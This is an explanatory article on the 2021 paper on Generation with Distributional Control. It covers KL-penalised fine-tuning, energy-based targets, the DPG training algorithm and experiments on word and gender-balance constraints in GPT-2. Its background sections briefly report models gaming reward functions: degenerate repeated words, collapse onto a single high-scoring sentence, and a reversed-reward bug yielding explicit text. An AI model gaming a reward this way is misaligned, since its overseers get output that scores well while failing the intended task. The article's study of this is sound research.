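# A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021)

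## Background: controlling a language model without damaging it

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, by Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman, proposes a method for changing what a language model writes after its main training is over. The user first specifies the probability distribution the model should have, which is the one that meets their requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model. A training algorithm then moves the model towards that distribution. They called the method Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), though the code repository expands the initials as "Generative Distributional Control". Elsahar and Dymetman worked at Naver Labs Europe, the French research laboratory of the Korean internet company Naver. Khalifa, from Cairo University, did the work as an intern there. They posted the paper in December 2020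 and presented it orally at ICLR 2021, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### A language model as a distribution over texts

A language model of the usual kind writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text x:

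a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

If the three tokens of a very short text have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the model will produce that text with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or once in a hundred tries on average. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the model is a probability distribution over texts. Here, *a* stands for the base model, before anyone tries to control it. The paper mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and was still a standard research model in 2020.

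GPT-2 learned from web pages and reproduces their patterns, including some that its users don't want. A user may want it to avoid toxic language, keep to one topic or stop repeating a stereotype. Each of these changes means moving probability from some texts to others. The resulting model is called the policy, π(x), a term from reinforcement learning. The same probabilities also hold everything the base model has learned about grammar and coherence, so a careless change can damage that too. Open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare an output with, so, as Khalifa and colleagues observe, the base model has to serve as the standard for fluency.

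### Why maximizing a reward degrades text

Researchers at the time often took their tools for this from reinforcement learning. They chose a reward R(x), a function that gives each text a number, and trained the policy to raise the average reward of its outputs:

average reward = Σₓ π(x) R(x)

The reward could be a translation metric, a classifier's estimate of how positive a text is, or a rule that somebody wrote by hand.

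Maximizing the average score does nothing to keep a policy's output varied. The average is highest when the policy writes only top-scoring texts. Suppose one text scores 0.97, another 0.96, and every other text scores much lower. A policy that alternates between these two averages 0.965. One that always writes the first averages 0.97, so it counts as better by this measure even though it produces only one text. Khalifa and colleagues note in a footnote that, for a real-valued reward without ties, the best distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Trained policies tend to stop short of this, which the researchers attribute to the networks' limited capacity.

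A reward that gives many texts the same score causes another problem. Suppose R(x) is 1 for every text that contains the word "Paris" and 0 for all others. Any policy whose outputs all contain "Paris" gets the maximum average reward, whether it produces varied, natural sentences or "Paris Paris Paris", so training can end at either kind of policy.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shows the damage that can result from training a language model only to maximize a reward. GPT-2 continued passages from books and was rewarded by a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The resulting model continued three different passages with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score corresponded to a text that is 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus, which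 rewards the model for spreading its probability over more texts, produced slightly more varied gibberish, so a lack of variety cannot have been the whole problem.

One can try to patch the reward instead. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters, and found that it could collect reward by producing the molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms. They blocked both with penalty terms. Such penalties work only for loopholes someone has noticed, and English prose has many more loopholes than molecular notation does.

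### The KL penalty

The more general remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base model. Jaques and colleagues took this idea from control theory and applied it to pretrained networks that wrote melodies and molecules, and Ziegler and colleagues carried it over to GPT-2. The policy then maximizes

average of R(x) under π − β · KL(π‖a)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

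KL(π‖a) = Σₓ π(x) log [π(x) / a(x)]

The KL divergence of the policy from the original model is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each text is under the policy than under the original model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A case with two outcomes makes it concrete. Sort all texts into those that mention a female character and those that do not. Say the base model splits them 10% to 90%, and the policy 50% to 50%. Then

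KL(π‖a) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Taken the other way round, KL(a‖π) is about 0.37, so this is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order of the two distributions matters. At the extremes it matters enormously. If the policy stops mentioning female characters altogether, KL(π‖a) is a mere 0.11, while KL(a‖π) is infinite, because the policy now gives probability zero to something the base model does a tenth of the time.

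The penalty discourages collapse. A policy that writes only one text has a divergence of −ln a(x) from the base model, which is 13.8 nats for a text that the base model would produce once in a million tries, and far more for a typical paragraph. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a β of 0.1 turns 13.8 nats into a deduction of 1.38, which is more than the maximum reward, while a β of 0.03 reduces the deduction to 0.41, which is less than the maximum. Ziegler and colleagues used these two values, on a different reward scale, for summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. In their experiments on style, they adjusted β during training to bring the divergence close to a chosen target, which was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Jaques and colleagues wrote the same trade-off with a constant c that divides the reward.

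Keeping the tuned model close to the base model did help. Jaques and colleagues rewarded their melody network for following rules of music theory. A version with no tie to the base network chose notes that the base network rated, on average, about as likely as a random pick from the 38 options. Versions with such a tie stayed closer. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's positive continuations to the base model's 88% of the time.

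A coding error in the same project reversed the reward but left intact the penalty that kept the policy close to natural language. The human labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening passage. The penalty kept this text coherent but did not correct the reversed reward.

Khalifa and colleagues had a different complaint, which is that the penalized objective does not state a requirement. It sets an exchange rate between reward and closeness to the base model, and for any β above zero the best policy still gives some probability to texts that break the rule. Balancing the two was also fiddly. They cite the "Plug and Play" method of Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, from 2020, which combined a KL penalty with reranking, early stopping and a further blending step to keep its text from degenerating.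 (In 2022 Elsahar and Dymetman, with Tomasz Korbak and others, would argue that the penalized objective has a target distribution of its own.)

### Requirements on each text and requirements on all of them

The example that Khalifa and colleagues use to introduce their approach is a model whose texts should all be about sports, and half of whose texts should mention a female character. They translate each wish into a feature, a number that a program can compute from one text. The feature φ₁(x) is 1 if a classifier labels x as being about sports and 0 if not, and φ₂(x) is 1 if x mentions a female character and 0 if not. The wishes then become statements about averages over the model's outputs:

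average of φ₁(x) = 1.0

average of φ₂(x) = 0.5

A number that never exceeds 1 can average 1 only if it is always 1, so the sports requirement applies to every individual text. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint. The requirement about female characters is a distributional constraint, which concerns how often they appear across all the texts, so no single text can meet or break it. A report on a women's final and a report on a men's final are both acceptable. The team's ICLR slides compare two small sets of sample sentences, one entirely positive and the other half positive. Two sentences, praising a phone and a hotel, appear in both sets, and nobody could tell from either sentence alone which set it came from.

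It is worth trying to write the second requirement as a reward, to see exactly where the attempt fails. Give every text that mentions a female character the score u and every other text the score v, and let f be the share of outputs that mention one. The average reward is

f · u + (1 − f) · v

which is a straight line in f. If u is larger than v, the best share is 100%. If v is larger, it is 0%. If they are equal, every share is as good as every other, including the one the base model started with. No choice of u and v singles out 50%. Finer scores that vary from text to text don't rescue the attempt, since the policy still does best by concentrating on whichever texts score highest.

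A KL penalty turns the line into a curve, and 50% can then be the best share if somebody tunes u, v and β to make it so. But no term in such a reward sets the target at 50%. The right values have to be found by trial and error or calculated from the desired distribution. GDC starts with that calculation.

The method's main intended use was to reduce social bias. *Debiasing large pretrained language models using distributional control* (Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa, 2021), written for a wider audience, explains that bias is a property of a collection of texts. One biography of a man is not a problem, but a model that writes almost no biographies of women is biased. A method that works on each text separately could only make every biography about a woman, which would replace one bias with another.

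The distributional view does not suit every task. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that in machine translation it can make sense to look for one good output per input, and a policy that concentrates on that output is adequate. Their argument is about open-ended writing, where people also want variety.

### Where the method came from

Much of the paper's method was about a year old. In September 2019, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman published *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, which proposed correcting a token-by-token model with features of the whole text. They objected that such a model may choose plausible next words while the text as a whole repeats itself or loses consistency. They therefore multiplied the base model's probability for a text by a factor that depends on the text's features. The products are non-negative scores that no longer add up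 to 1, and a function that assigns such scores is called an energy-based model (EBM). Dividing each score by Z, the sum of all the scores, restores a proper distribution. However, an EBM can only score a finished text and offers no direct way to write one token by token.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, published by the same authors in December 2019, introduced Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), an algorithm that trains an ordinary policy to match an EBM. The policy learns to produce each sequence with probability roughly proportional to its EBM score. The paper already explicitly distinguishes this from maximizing the score as a reward, which would tend to concentrate the policy on a few sequences.

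Parshakova and colleagues tested this on strings of thirty 0s and 1s that all contained a fixed pattern. Starting from 500 example strings, the trained policies produced the pattern about 280 times as often, on average, as a plain network trained on the same examples. With 20,000 examples, the two produced it almost equally often. This was a toy setting, with a two-symbol vocabulary and a feature that directly flagged the pattern. The features' averages also had to match those measured in the training data, whereas GDC lets a person choose the averages and applies the technique to a large pretrained language model.

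While preparing the final version of their paper, Khalifa and colleagues came across a precursor to GDC, a 2001 paper by Ronald Rosenfeld, Stanley Chen and Xiaojin Zhu on whole-sentence exponential language models. The same three researchers had worked on the idea in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models* (1999). Their models compute the probability of a sentence directly from its features, which can be any property that a program can calculate. In 1999 they took these features from a simple grammatical parser and started from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They wanted a more accurate model of English. GDC uses the same mathematical form, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this form already gave global control over texts, without any neural network.

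## How constraints determine the target distribution

Many distributions can have the feature averages that a GDC user asks for. If half of all biographies should be about women, a model could alternate between two memorized biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, and meet the requirement exactly. Khalifa and colleagues rule out such solutions by choosing the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet the requirement.

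Let C be the set of all distributions c over texts under which each feature φᵢ has its required average μᵢ. The target distribution is then

p = the member c of C with the smallest KL(c‖a)

The reverse order, KL(a‖c), would not work for pointwise constraints. It is infinite for any c that excludes a text the base model could generate, so every candidate would be infinitely far from the base model and none would be closest.

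The problem generalizes the maximum entropy principle, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Jaynes recommended that someone who knows only a few averages adopt the distribution with the highest entropy that matches them, since it assumes the least beyond those averages. If the base model a were uniform over N possible texts, KL(c‖a) would equal log N minus the entropy of c, so the closest distribution c that meets the constraints would be the one with the highest entropy. A uniform base model would be useless for language, because requiring the word "Paris" would produce random strings of tokens containing "Paris". With a trained base model, whatever the constraints leave open follows the patterns of ordinary text.

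### The form of the solution

The paper's Theorem 1 restates results that Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, had collected in a tutorial. It assumes that there are finitely many texts (so texts have a maximum length), that the base model gives each of them some probability, and that at least one distribution meets the constraints. Exactly one closest distribution then exists. It is p(x) = P(x)/Z, where P is an EBM of the form

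P(x) = a(x) · s(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₖφₖ(x))

The support condition s(x) is 1 if at least one distribution in C gives the text x a positive probability, and 0 otherwise. The λs are fixed numbers, one per feature. The factor that multiplies a(x) therefore depends on the constraints and the text's features, but on nothing else about the text.

By the second part of the theorem, normalizing a(x) · exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(x)) with suitable λs gives a distribution arbitrarily close to the target, even without the support condition. Khalifa and colleagues use this simpler form whenever some of the constraints are distributional.

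The third part is the Pythagorean identity, which holds for every c in C:

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

The name comes from an analogy between KL divergence and squared distance, with the right angle at p. Uniqueness follows in two lines:

KL(c‖p) is never negative, so KL(c‖a) ≥ KL(p‖a) for every c in C.

The two sides are equal only if KL(c‖p) = 0, which means that c = p.

The identity follows from the exponential form of p. On every text that s(x) permits, log[p(x)/a(x)] equals Σλᵢφᵢ(x) − log Z. The features have the same averages under every distribution in C, so this expression does too. Its average is KL(p‖a) under p and KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p) under c.

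### When every text must pass

For purely pointwise constraints the formula becomes much simpler. Let b(x) be 1 if a text passes every test and 0 if it fails any. A distribution that always writes one particular passing text meets the constraints, so s(x) is 1 for every passing text. A distribution that ever writes a failing text breaks them, so s(x) is 0 for the rest. All the features equal 1 on passing texts, which makes the exponential the same constant for each of them, and division by Z removes it. What remains is

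p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, with Z = Σₓ a(x) b(x)

Z is now the probability that the base model writes a passing text, and p is the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. Sampling from the base model and discarding every text that fails would give the same distribution. Passing texts keep their relative probabilities, so if a natural sentence about Paris is a million times more likely than "Paris Paris Paris" under the base model, the same is true under the target.

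The target distribution makes each text that satisfies the constraint 1/Z times as probable as it was under the base model, where Z is the fraction of the base model's output that satisfies the constraint. The target's KL divergence from the base model is therefore −log Z, the smallest possible for any distribution that fully satisfies the constraint. This is 6.9 nats for a property found in 1 text in 1,000, roughly the frequency of "amazing" in GPT-2's output, and 9.3 nats for "Vampire", which appears in 9 texts in 100,000. A KL penalty adjusted to hold a policy within 6 nats of GPT-2 would prevent full compliance in both cases, whatever the reward.

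*Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024) uses Theorem 1 to find the model closest to the original that never produces certain unwanted outputs. That model gives the unwanted outputs zero probability and scales up the probabilities of all other outputs by the same factor.

### When a percentage must change

For their experiments on bias, Khalifa and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 with further training on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, and they wanted 50%. With a single feature, φ(x) = 1 for a biography of a woman, the score is a(x) · exp(λ) for women and a(x) for everybody else. One can find λ by hand:

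odds in the base model = 0.074 / 0.926 ≈ 0.080

odds in the target = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

exp(λ) = 1 / 0.080 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53

After normalization, each biography of a woman is about 6.8 times as probable as before, and each of the others about 0.54 times. The distance from the base model is

KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats

Writing only about women would take 2.6 nats, four times as much.

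Suppose a base model writes only about scientists and artists, and most of the women it writes about are artists. The table uses invented figures to show the model's output, followed by the target distributions for two sets of constraints.

| Biographies of | Base model | 50% women | 50% women and 50% science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in science | 10% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Men in science | 40% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
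| Women in the arts | 25% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| Men in the arts | 25% | 19.2% | 16.7% |

If the only constraint is 50% women, its λ is 0.62 and the share of science falls from 50% to 45%. Keeping science at 50% requires a second constraint, with a λ of 0.22. Adding it raises the λ for women to 0.69, so the two λs have to be found together.

Even with both constraints met, women account for only a third of the science biographies. In all three columns the odds that a biography is about a woman are four times as high in the arts as in science, because separate factors for gender and profession cannot change that ratio. Parity within science requires another constraint, for example a third feature for women in science with a required average of 25%.

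### Finding λ from samples

For real texts nobody has such a table, so Algorithm 1 in the paper estimates the λs from samples:

1. Draw N texts from the base model and compute their features. Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000.
2. For a trial set of λs, give each text the weight w = exp(Σλᵢφᵢ(x)), which is P(x)/a(x).
3. Estimate each feature's average under the target as Σwφ / Σw, summing over the sampled texts.
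4. Adjust the λs by gradient descent until the squared differences between the estimated and required averages add up to less than 0.01.

Estimating averages under one distribution with weighted samples from another is called importance sampling. This version is self-normalized, meaning that it divides by the sum of the weights, so it doesn't require knowing Z. Every trial uses the same 20,000 texts and changes only their weights. In the biography example, about 1,480 of the texts would be about women. Giving each of these a weight of 12.5 makes their total weight about equal to that of the other 18,520, which have a weight of 1 each.

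The stopping rule is loose. With one constraint, an error of just under 0.1 satisfies it, so a search for 50% that starts from 7.4% may stop just above 40%. The target would then be inaccurate before policy training begins. The Naver group's later software library, *disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), lets users set both the tolerance and the number of samples. It also uses a different error measure, the KL divergence from the true target to the current estimate of it. The gradient of this divergence for each λ is the estimated average minus the required one. The gradient of the squared error also contains the feature's variance, which is close to zero for a rare feature, so a search that uses the squared error starts slowly.

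*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) also uses self-normalized importance sampling to approximate a base language model reweighted by the exponential of a reward. This distribution is close in form to the target distribution described here.

### Rare features and small samples

A feature found in 1 text in 10,000 appears twice, on average, in 20,000 samples. About one time in seven it does not appear at all, and then no λ can raise its estimated frequency above zero. If it appears four times, the estimated base rate is double the true one, and a λ chosen to produce 50% really produces 33%. The problem gets worse with several features, because the few texts with a rare feature are also the only sample of how the other features are distributed among such texts. In one of the paper's experiments, the target is biographies of scientists only, half of them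 women. Scientists make up 1.2% of the base model's output. If gender and profession were independent there, 20,000 samples would contain about 18 women scientists, and those 18 would receive half the total weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL(p‖a)) samples, and that the self-normalized version needs about the same number. That is about 2 samples for the change from 7.4% to 50%, and 1,000 for a rule that 1 text in 1,000 satisfies. Estimates fail with samples below this scale, and precise estimates need many more. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that measuring the frequency of a rare event to within about 10% takes 100 divided by its probability, or 100,000 samples for a 1-in-1,000 event.

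The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For the change to 50% women it is about 5,500 out of 20,000, which is large enough. But the measure fails in the worst case, when the rare property never appears in the sample, because all the texts then have the same weight and the effective sample size is the full 20,000.

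### Contradictory, absolute and later constraints

If no distribution satisfies the constraints, the set C is empty and there is no target, but Algorithm 1 can still return an answer. Suppose one constraint sets a feature at 45% and another sets the same feature at 55%. The squared error is smallest at 50%, where it is 0.005. This is below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops as if it had succeeded. With 40% and 60%, the smallest error is 0.02, so the algorithm never meets the stopping rule. When constraints conflict, generalized iterative scaling, an older way to fit the same exponential form, instead minimizes the KL divergence between the achieved averages and the required ones, as Csiszár shows in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*.

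Hybrid constraints, which combine rules that every text must satisfy with target percentages, cause a milder difficulty. Without the support condition, no finite λ brings a feature's average to exactly 1. If scientists start at 1.2%, a λ of 5 raises their share to 64% and a λ of 10 raises it to 99.6%. Reaching exactly 100% would require an infinite λ, so Khalifa and colleagues cap λ at a large value. Csiszár and Shields use a similar idea in their proof, approaching the limit through slightly weaker constraints.

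Percentage constraints can also combine to imply an absolute rule. One experiment sets targets of 40% art, 40% science, 10% business and politics, and 10% sports, which add up to 100%. In the base model, these shares add up to only about 42%. If no biography could belong to two categories, the targets would rule out every biography outside all four. Categories can overlap, since a text that mentions both a poet and a politician counts in both, but the targets still leave less room for other biographies than the separate percentages suggest.

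Adding constraints in stages gives the same target as imposing them all at once. If p is the closest distribution to the base model a that meets the first constraints, then the closest distribution to p that meets the old and new constraints together is also the closest to a. This follows from the Pythagorean identity. Any distribution c that meets all the constraints also meets the first ones, so KL(c‖a) and KL(c‖p) differ by the fixed amount KL(p‖a), and the same c minimizes both. In general, the old λs are only a starting point for fitting the new target, although Khalifa and colleagues conclude that they carry over directly. In the invented example, keeping the λ for women at 0.62 and fitting only the one for science would leave women at 48%.

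Csiszár and Shields prove a similar result for the case where the percentages change but the features stay the same. It holds only if the old constraints did not rule out any text completely, since reweighting cannot bring back a text whose probability is zero. They also note that, within a broad family of measures called f-divergences, only KL has either property.

### What the features leave out

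All these guarantees apply to the features as the program computes them. In the experiments, the feature for women depends on the percentage of a text's pronouns that are female. The features for professions are word lists. The science list includes "student", "historian" and "philosopher", and the business and politics list includes "queen" and "king". Seven of the paper's eleven randomly selected science biographies, all generated by trained policies, are about philosophers.

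The target distribution multiplies the probabilities of texts with the same feature values by the same factor, so it favors false positives as much as genuine cases. If a property is rare, most of the texts a classifier accepts can be false positives. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the original model's texts has some property, and a classifier detects all of these but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. If the constraint is that every text must pass the classifier, the target satisfies it exactly, but only about 9% of its texts have the property. A more accurate λ or a better-trained policy would not help, because the error is in the definition of φ.

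The user also chooses the percentages. Khalifa and colleagues cite an estimate that 18.58% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are about women. A user who wanted the model to reflect Wikipedia could set the constraint to that figure. This requires a λ of about 1.05 and moves the target only 0.07 nats from the base model. The theorem gives an optimal target for either 18.58% or 50%, but no basis for choosing between them.

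## Training a model to match the target, and the results

The λs complete the EBM, but it can still only score finished texts. To write a new one, a language model has to choose each token before it knows how the text will end. Suppose every text must contain "Paris". The target's probability for the next token is then

p(next | so far) = a(next | so far) · V(so far, next) / V(so far)

where V is the chance that the base model, continuing from that point, ends up with a text containing "Paris". An exact V requires a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so a 25-token text that has reached its tenth token can continue in more than 10⁷⁰ ways.

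Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, proved that no efficient token-by-token model can match the target exactly in every case, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. They imagined a base model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. If a token-by-token model matched this target exactly, one could tell from its probabilities whether a given puzzle has a solution, and for some kinds of puzzle no efficient program can determine that. The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't limit how closely a model can approximate the target for a rule like "Paris".

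Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo reach the target in the limit, but Khalifa and colleagues considered them too slow, and it is hard to tell when they have converged. GDC instead trains an ordinary policy to approximate the target. This training takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and generating each text afterwards takes little.

### Distributional Policy Gradient

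The training minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π). Since the target p is fixed, this amounts to raising the average of log π(x) over texts drawn from p. Ordinary language-model training does the same with a collection of example texts, but here nobody has examples from p. DPG therefore draws texts from another distribution, the proposal q, and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

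gradient of KL(p‖π) = − average under q of [p(x)/q(x)] · ∇ log π(x)

The term ∇ log π(x) gives the direction to change the network's parameters to make the text x more probable. Computing p(x) would require Z, but using P(x) instead only multiplies every update by the same constant, which is equivalent to choosing a different learning rate.

The version in the 2021 paper, KL-adaptive DPG, works as follows:

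1. Set both the policy π and the proposal q to the base model.
2. Draw a batch of texts from q.
3. Give each text the weight P(x)/q(x), and change the policy's parameters by the learning rate times this weight times ∇ log π(x).
4. After 20,480 texts, or ten batches, estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q). If the policy is closer to the target than the proposal is, make a copy of the policy the new proposal.
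5. Return to step 2.

The weights keep the policy from collapsing. Suppose two texts both pass the test and are equally likely under the base model, but the proposal has come to generate one three times as often as the other. That text appears three times as often in training, but with a third of the weight each time, so both texts have the same total influence. An algorithm that gives a full reward each time either text appears reinforces the more frequent one more, which makes it more frequent still.

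The original DPG also replaced its proposal from time to time, but decided when to do so by testing the policy on held-out example texts. Without examples, Khalifa and colleagues estimated the divergence from the weighted samples themselves:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · average under q of [P(x)/q(x)] · log[P(x)/π(x)]

Z does matter here, and it equals the average of P(x)/q(x) under the proposal q. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of Z from all the texts drawn so far.

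### Why the proposal has to change

If a word occurs in 1 text in 1,000, a batch of 2,048 texts from the base model contains about two with the word. The other 2,046 have a weight of zero, so they contribute nothing. For a word found in 1 text in 10,000, about four in five batches contain no useful texts. A proposal that has learned to use the word in half of its texts supplies about a thousand useful texts per batch.

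Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which occur in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts. For each word, they trained for 10,000 updates with three random seeds. The adaptive versions converged much faster than a version that kept drawing from the base model, and the gap was larger for rarer words. Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence for the test in step 4 made little difference. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities.

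### Seventeen rules for individual texts

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, so the scores are now dated, though the comparison between training methods is less so. The experiments covered 17 pointwise constraints. Nine required a particular word, four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics, and four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

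GDC had three competitors:

- REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for every text that passes.
- REINFORCE with P(x) as the reward. It has the same information about the target as GDC but looks for the highest-scoring text.
- The KL-penalty method of Ziegler and colleagues.

Plain REINFORCE soon satisfied the constraints almost completely, but with repetitive text such as "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". With P(x) as the reward, it tended to settle on a single fluent sentence. On average, Ziegler's method satisfied the constraints slightly better than GDC, but its outputs were less diverse and its training was much less stable. GDC had the lowest divergence from GPT-2 and the best diversity overall. Its constraint scores were below 100% when training stopped, but they were still rising.

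The "very positive" constraint shows that a model can score well while repeating the same few texts. Out of 10,000 texts from Ziegler's method, 4,418 were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", and another 3,560 were copies of one other text. REINFORCE with P(x) wrote the journalism sentence all 10,000 times. The GDC texts shown for comparison each occurred once. The sentence itself is fine, so a measure of repetition within a single text would not have caught the problem. Khalifa and colleagues therefore also used Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences different outputs share. They report that Ziegler's method lacked variety in this way in 5 of the 17 experiments, so this example is one of its bad cases.

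GDC also came closest to the target, as measured by KL(p‖π). It trains on that quantity, so the measure favors it over the other methods, and the diversity scores are better evidence. Two settings also favored GDC. It used 2,048 texts per update against 256 for Ziegler's method, and the learning curves are plotted by update, so at any point on them GDC had used eight times as many texts. The penalty in Ziegler's method was set to target a divergence of 6 nats from GPT-2, and a policy at exactly that distance could include "Vampire" in at most about 71% of its texts.

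The length of training is unclear because the paper gives two figures, 30,000 updates in the main text and 3,000 in the appendix. Each GDC run would have used 61 million sampled texts by the first figure or 6 million by the second. The longest run took about 72 hours on two graphics processors.

### Against PPLM and CTRL

A smaller test compared GDC with two other methods for controlling sentiment, PPLM and CTRL. PPLM ("Plug and Play") adjusts GPT-2's internal activations while it continues a given opening. CTRL is a separate model with 1.63 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as GPT-2 small. Its developers trained it to respond to codes such as "Reviews Rating: 5.0". Each method generated 100 continuations for each of five openings, such as "The chicken" and "The lake". GDC's training had not included any of these openings.

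| Method | Positive when asked for positive | Negative when asked for negative |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 52% | 14% |
| CTRL, same sampling settings as the others | 28% | 16% |
| CTRL, its developers' settings | 78% | 44% |
| GDC | 56% | 51% |

CTRL clearly beat GDC on positive sentiment when sampled with the lower temperature and repetition penalty that its developers recommend. It also repeated words less within each text, although most of its output was in the form of product reviews. Khalifa and colleagues measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 small, and GDC's text was the most predictable. This measure favors GDC because its policy started out as GPT-2 small.

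### Six experiments on biographies

The distributional experiments used the version of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia biographies. They included no competing methods, because an ordinary reward cannot express a percentage. The figures below come from the paper's results table and differ slightly from those in its running text.

| Experiment | Property | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
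| 1 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| 2 | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 3 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| 4 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 5 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| | Business and politics | 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
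| 6 | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved toward its target. Business and politics started close to its target and stayed there while the shares of the other three professions changed. But the policies fell well short of the targets that were furthest from the starting shares. In the first experiment, the share of women rose about two thirds of the way to 50%. The share for science, the rarest profession, rose about half of the way to 40%, and the policy for scientists has the lowest scores for both of its constraints among the four hybrids.

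The loose stopping rule for the λs can explain only part of this. At worst, it would have put the real targets just above 40% for women and just above 30% for science, and the policies missed even those.

The pronoun counts and word lists behind these figures are also crude. For example, one sample describes "an american actress, singer, and beauty pageant contestant" but continues with "he is also a journalist", and the table does not mark it as female.

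It is also unclear how well the percentages describe the policy itself. Khalifa and colleagues measured the starting share of women, about 7%, under top-p sampling with p = 0.9. At each step, this method keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If a model gives "he" 92% and "she" 8%, top-p sampling never picks "she". This truncation changes the model's distribution, while the target is defined for plain sampling. The team used plain sampling for the KL estimates and top-p for the diversity scores, but they do not specify which they used for the final percentages.

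Two of the eleven science biographies printed as samples, supposedly chosen at random, describe the same invented German philosopher with the same dates and wording. Unless this is a copying error in the table, the policy gave surprisingly high probability to a single text.

### What limited the policies

Khalifa and colleagues asked whether a word-by-word model can learn such constraints at all. They drew a million texts from GPT-2 small, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". This rate is more than four times the 1 in 1,000 they report elsewhere for the word. The kept texts are samples from the target distribution, so ordinary training on them needs no importance weights. They set 500 aside for validation and trained GPT-2 on the rest.

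The model predicted the validation texts best at the point in training when only 56% of its outputs contained "amazing". Further training raised that percentage but made the predictions worse, a sign that the model was memorizing the training texts.

This shows that about 4,100 examples were too few to teach the rule without overfitting. GPT-2 small can do better than 56%, since GDC reached a higher rate on the same word with the same network. Khalifa and colleagues accept that a much larger set of examples might work better, but they doubt that the architecture is well suited to a rule that a word must appear somewhere in the text.

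Kim and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with Gemma-2B, a Google model roughly twenty times as large. "Amazing" appeared in 0.23% of its 30-token texts before training and 41.6% after training with DPG. For the same number of sampled texts, DPG came closer to the target than ordinary training on filtered examples, which eventually stopped improving. The larger model still fell short of the target, but training was limited to 800,000 samples, so the result may not show the best it could do.

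They closed the remaining gap by filtering: the trained policy writes texts until one passes. At 41.6% this takes 2.4 attempts on average, compared with 435 for the base model. The result always satisfies the constraint, and the Pythagorean identity limits how far it can be from the target:

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖filtered policy) − log(share of texts that pass)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so lowering KL(p‖π) puts a tighter limit on both the distortion and the number of attempts. Prompting the base model for the word "amazing" and then filtering also gave full compliance, but the texts were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. Filtering individual texts cannot fix the biography results, because no single biography can break a 50% rule.

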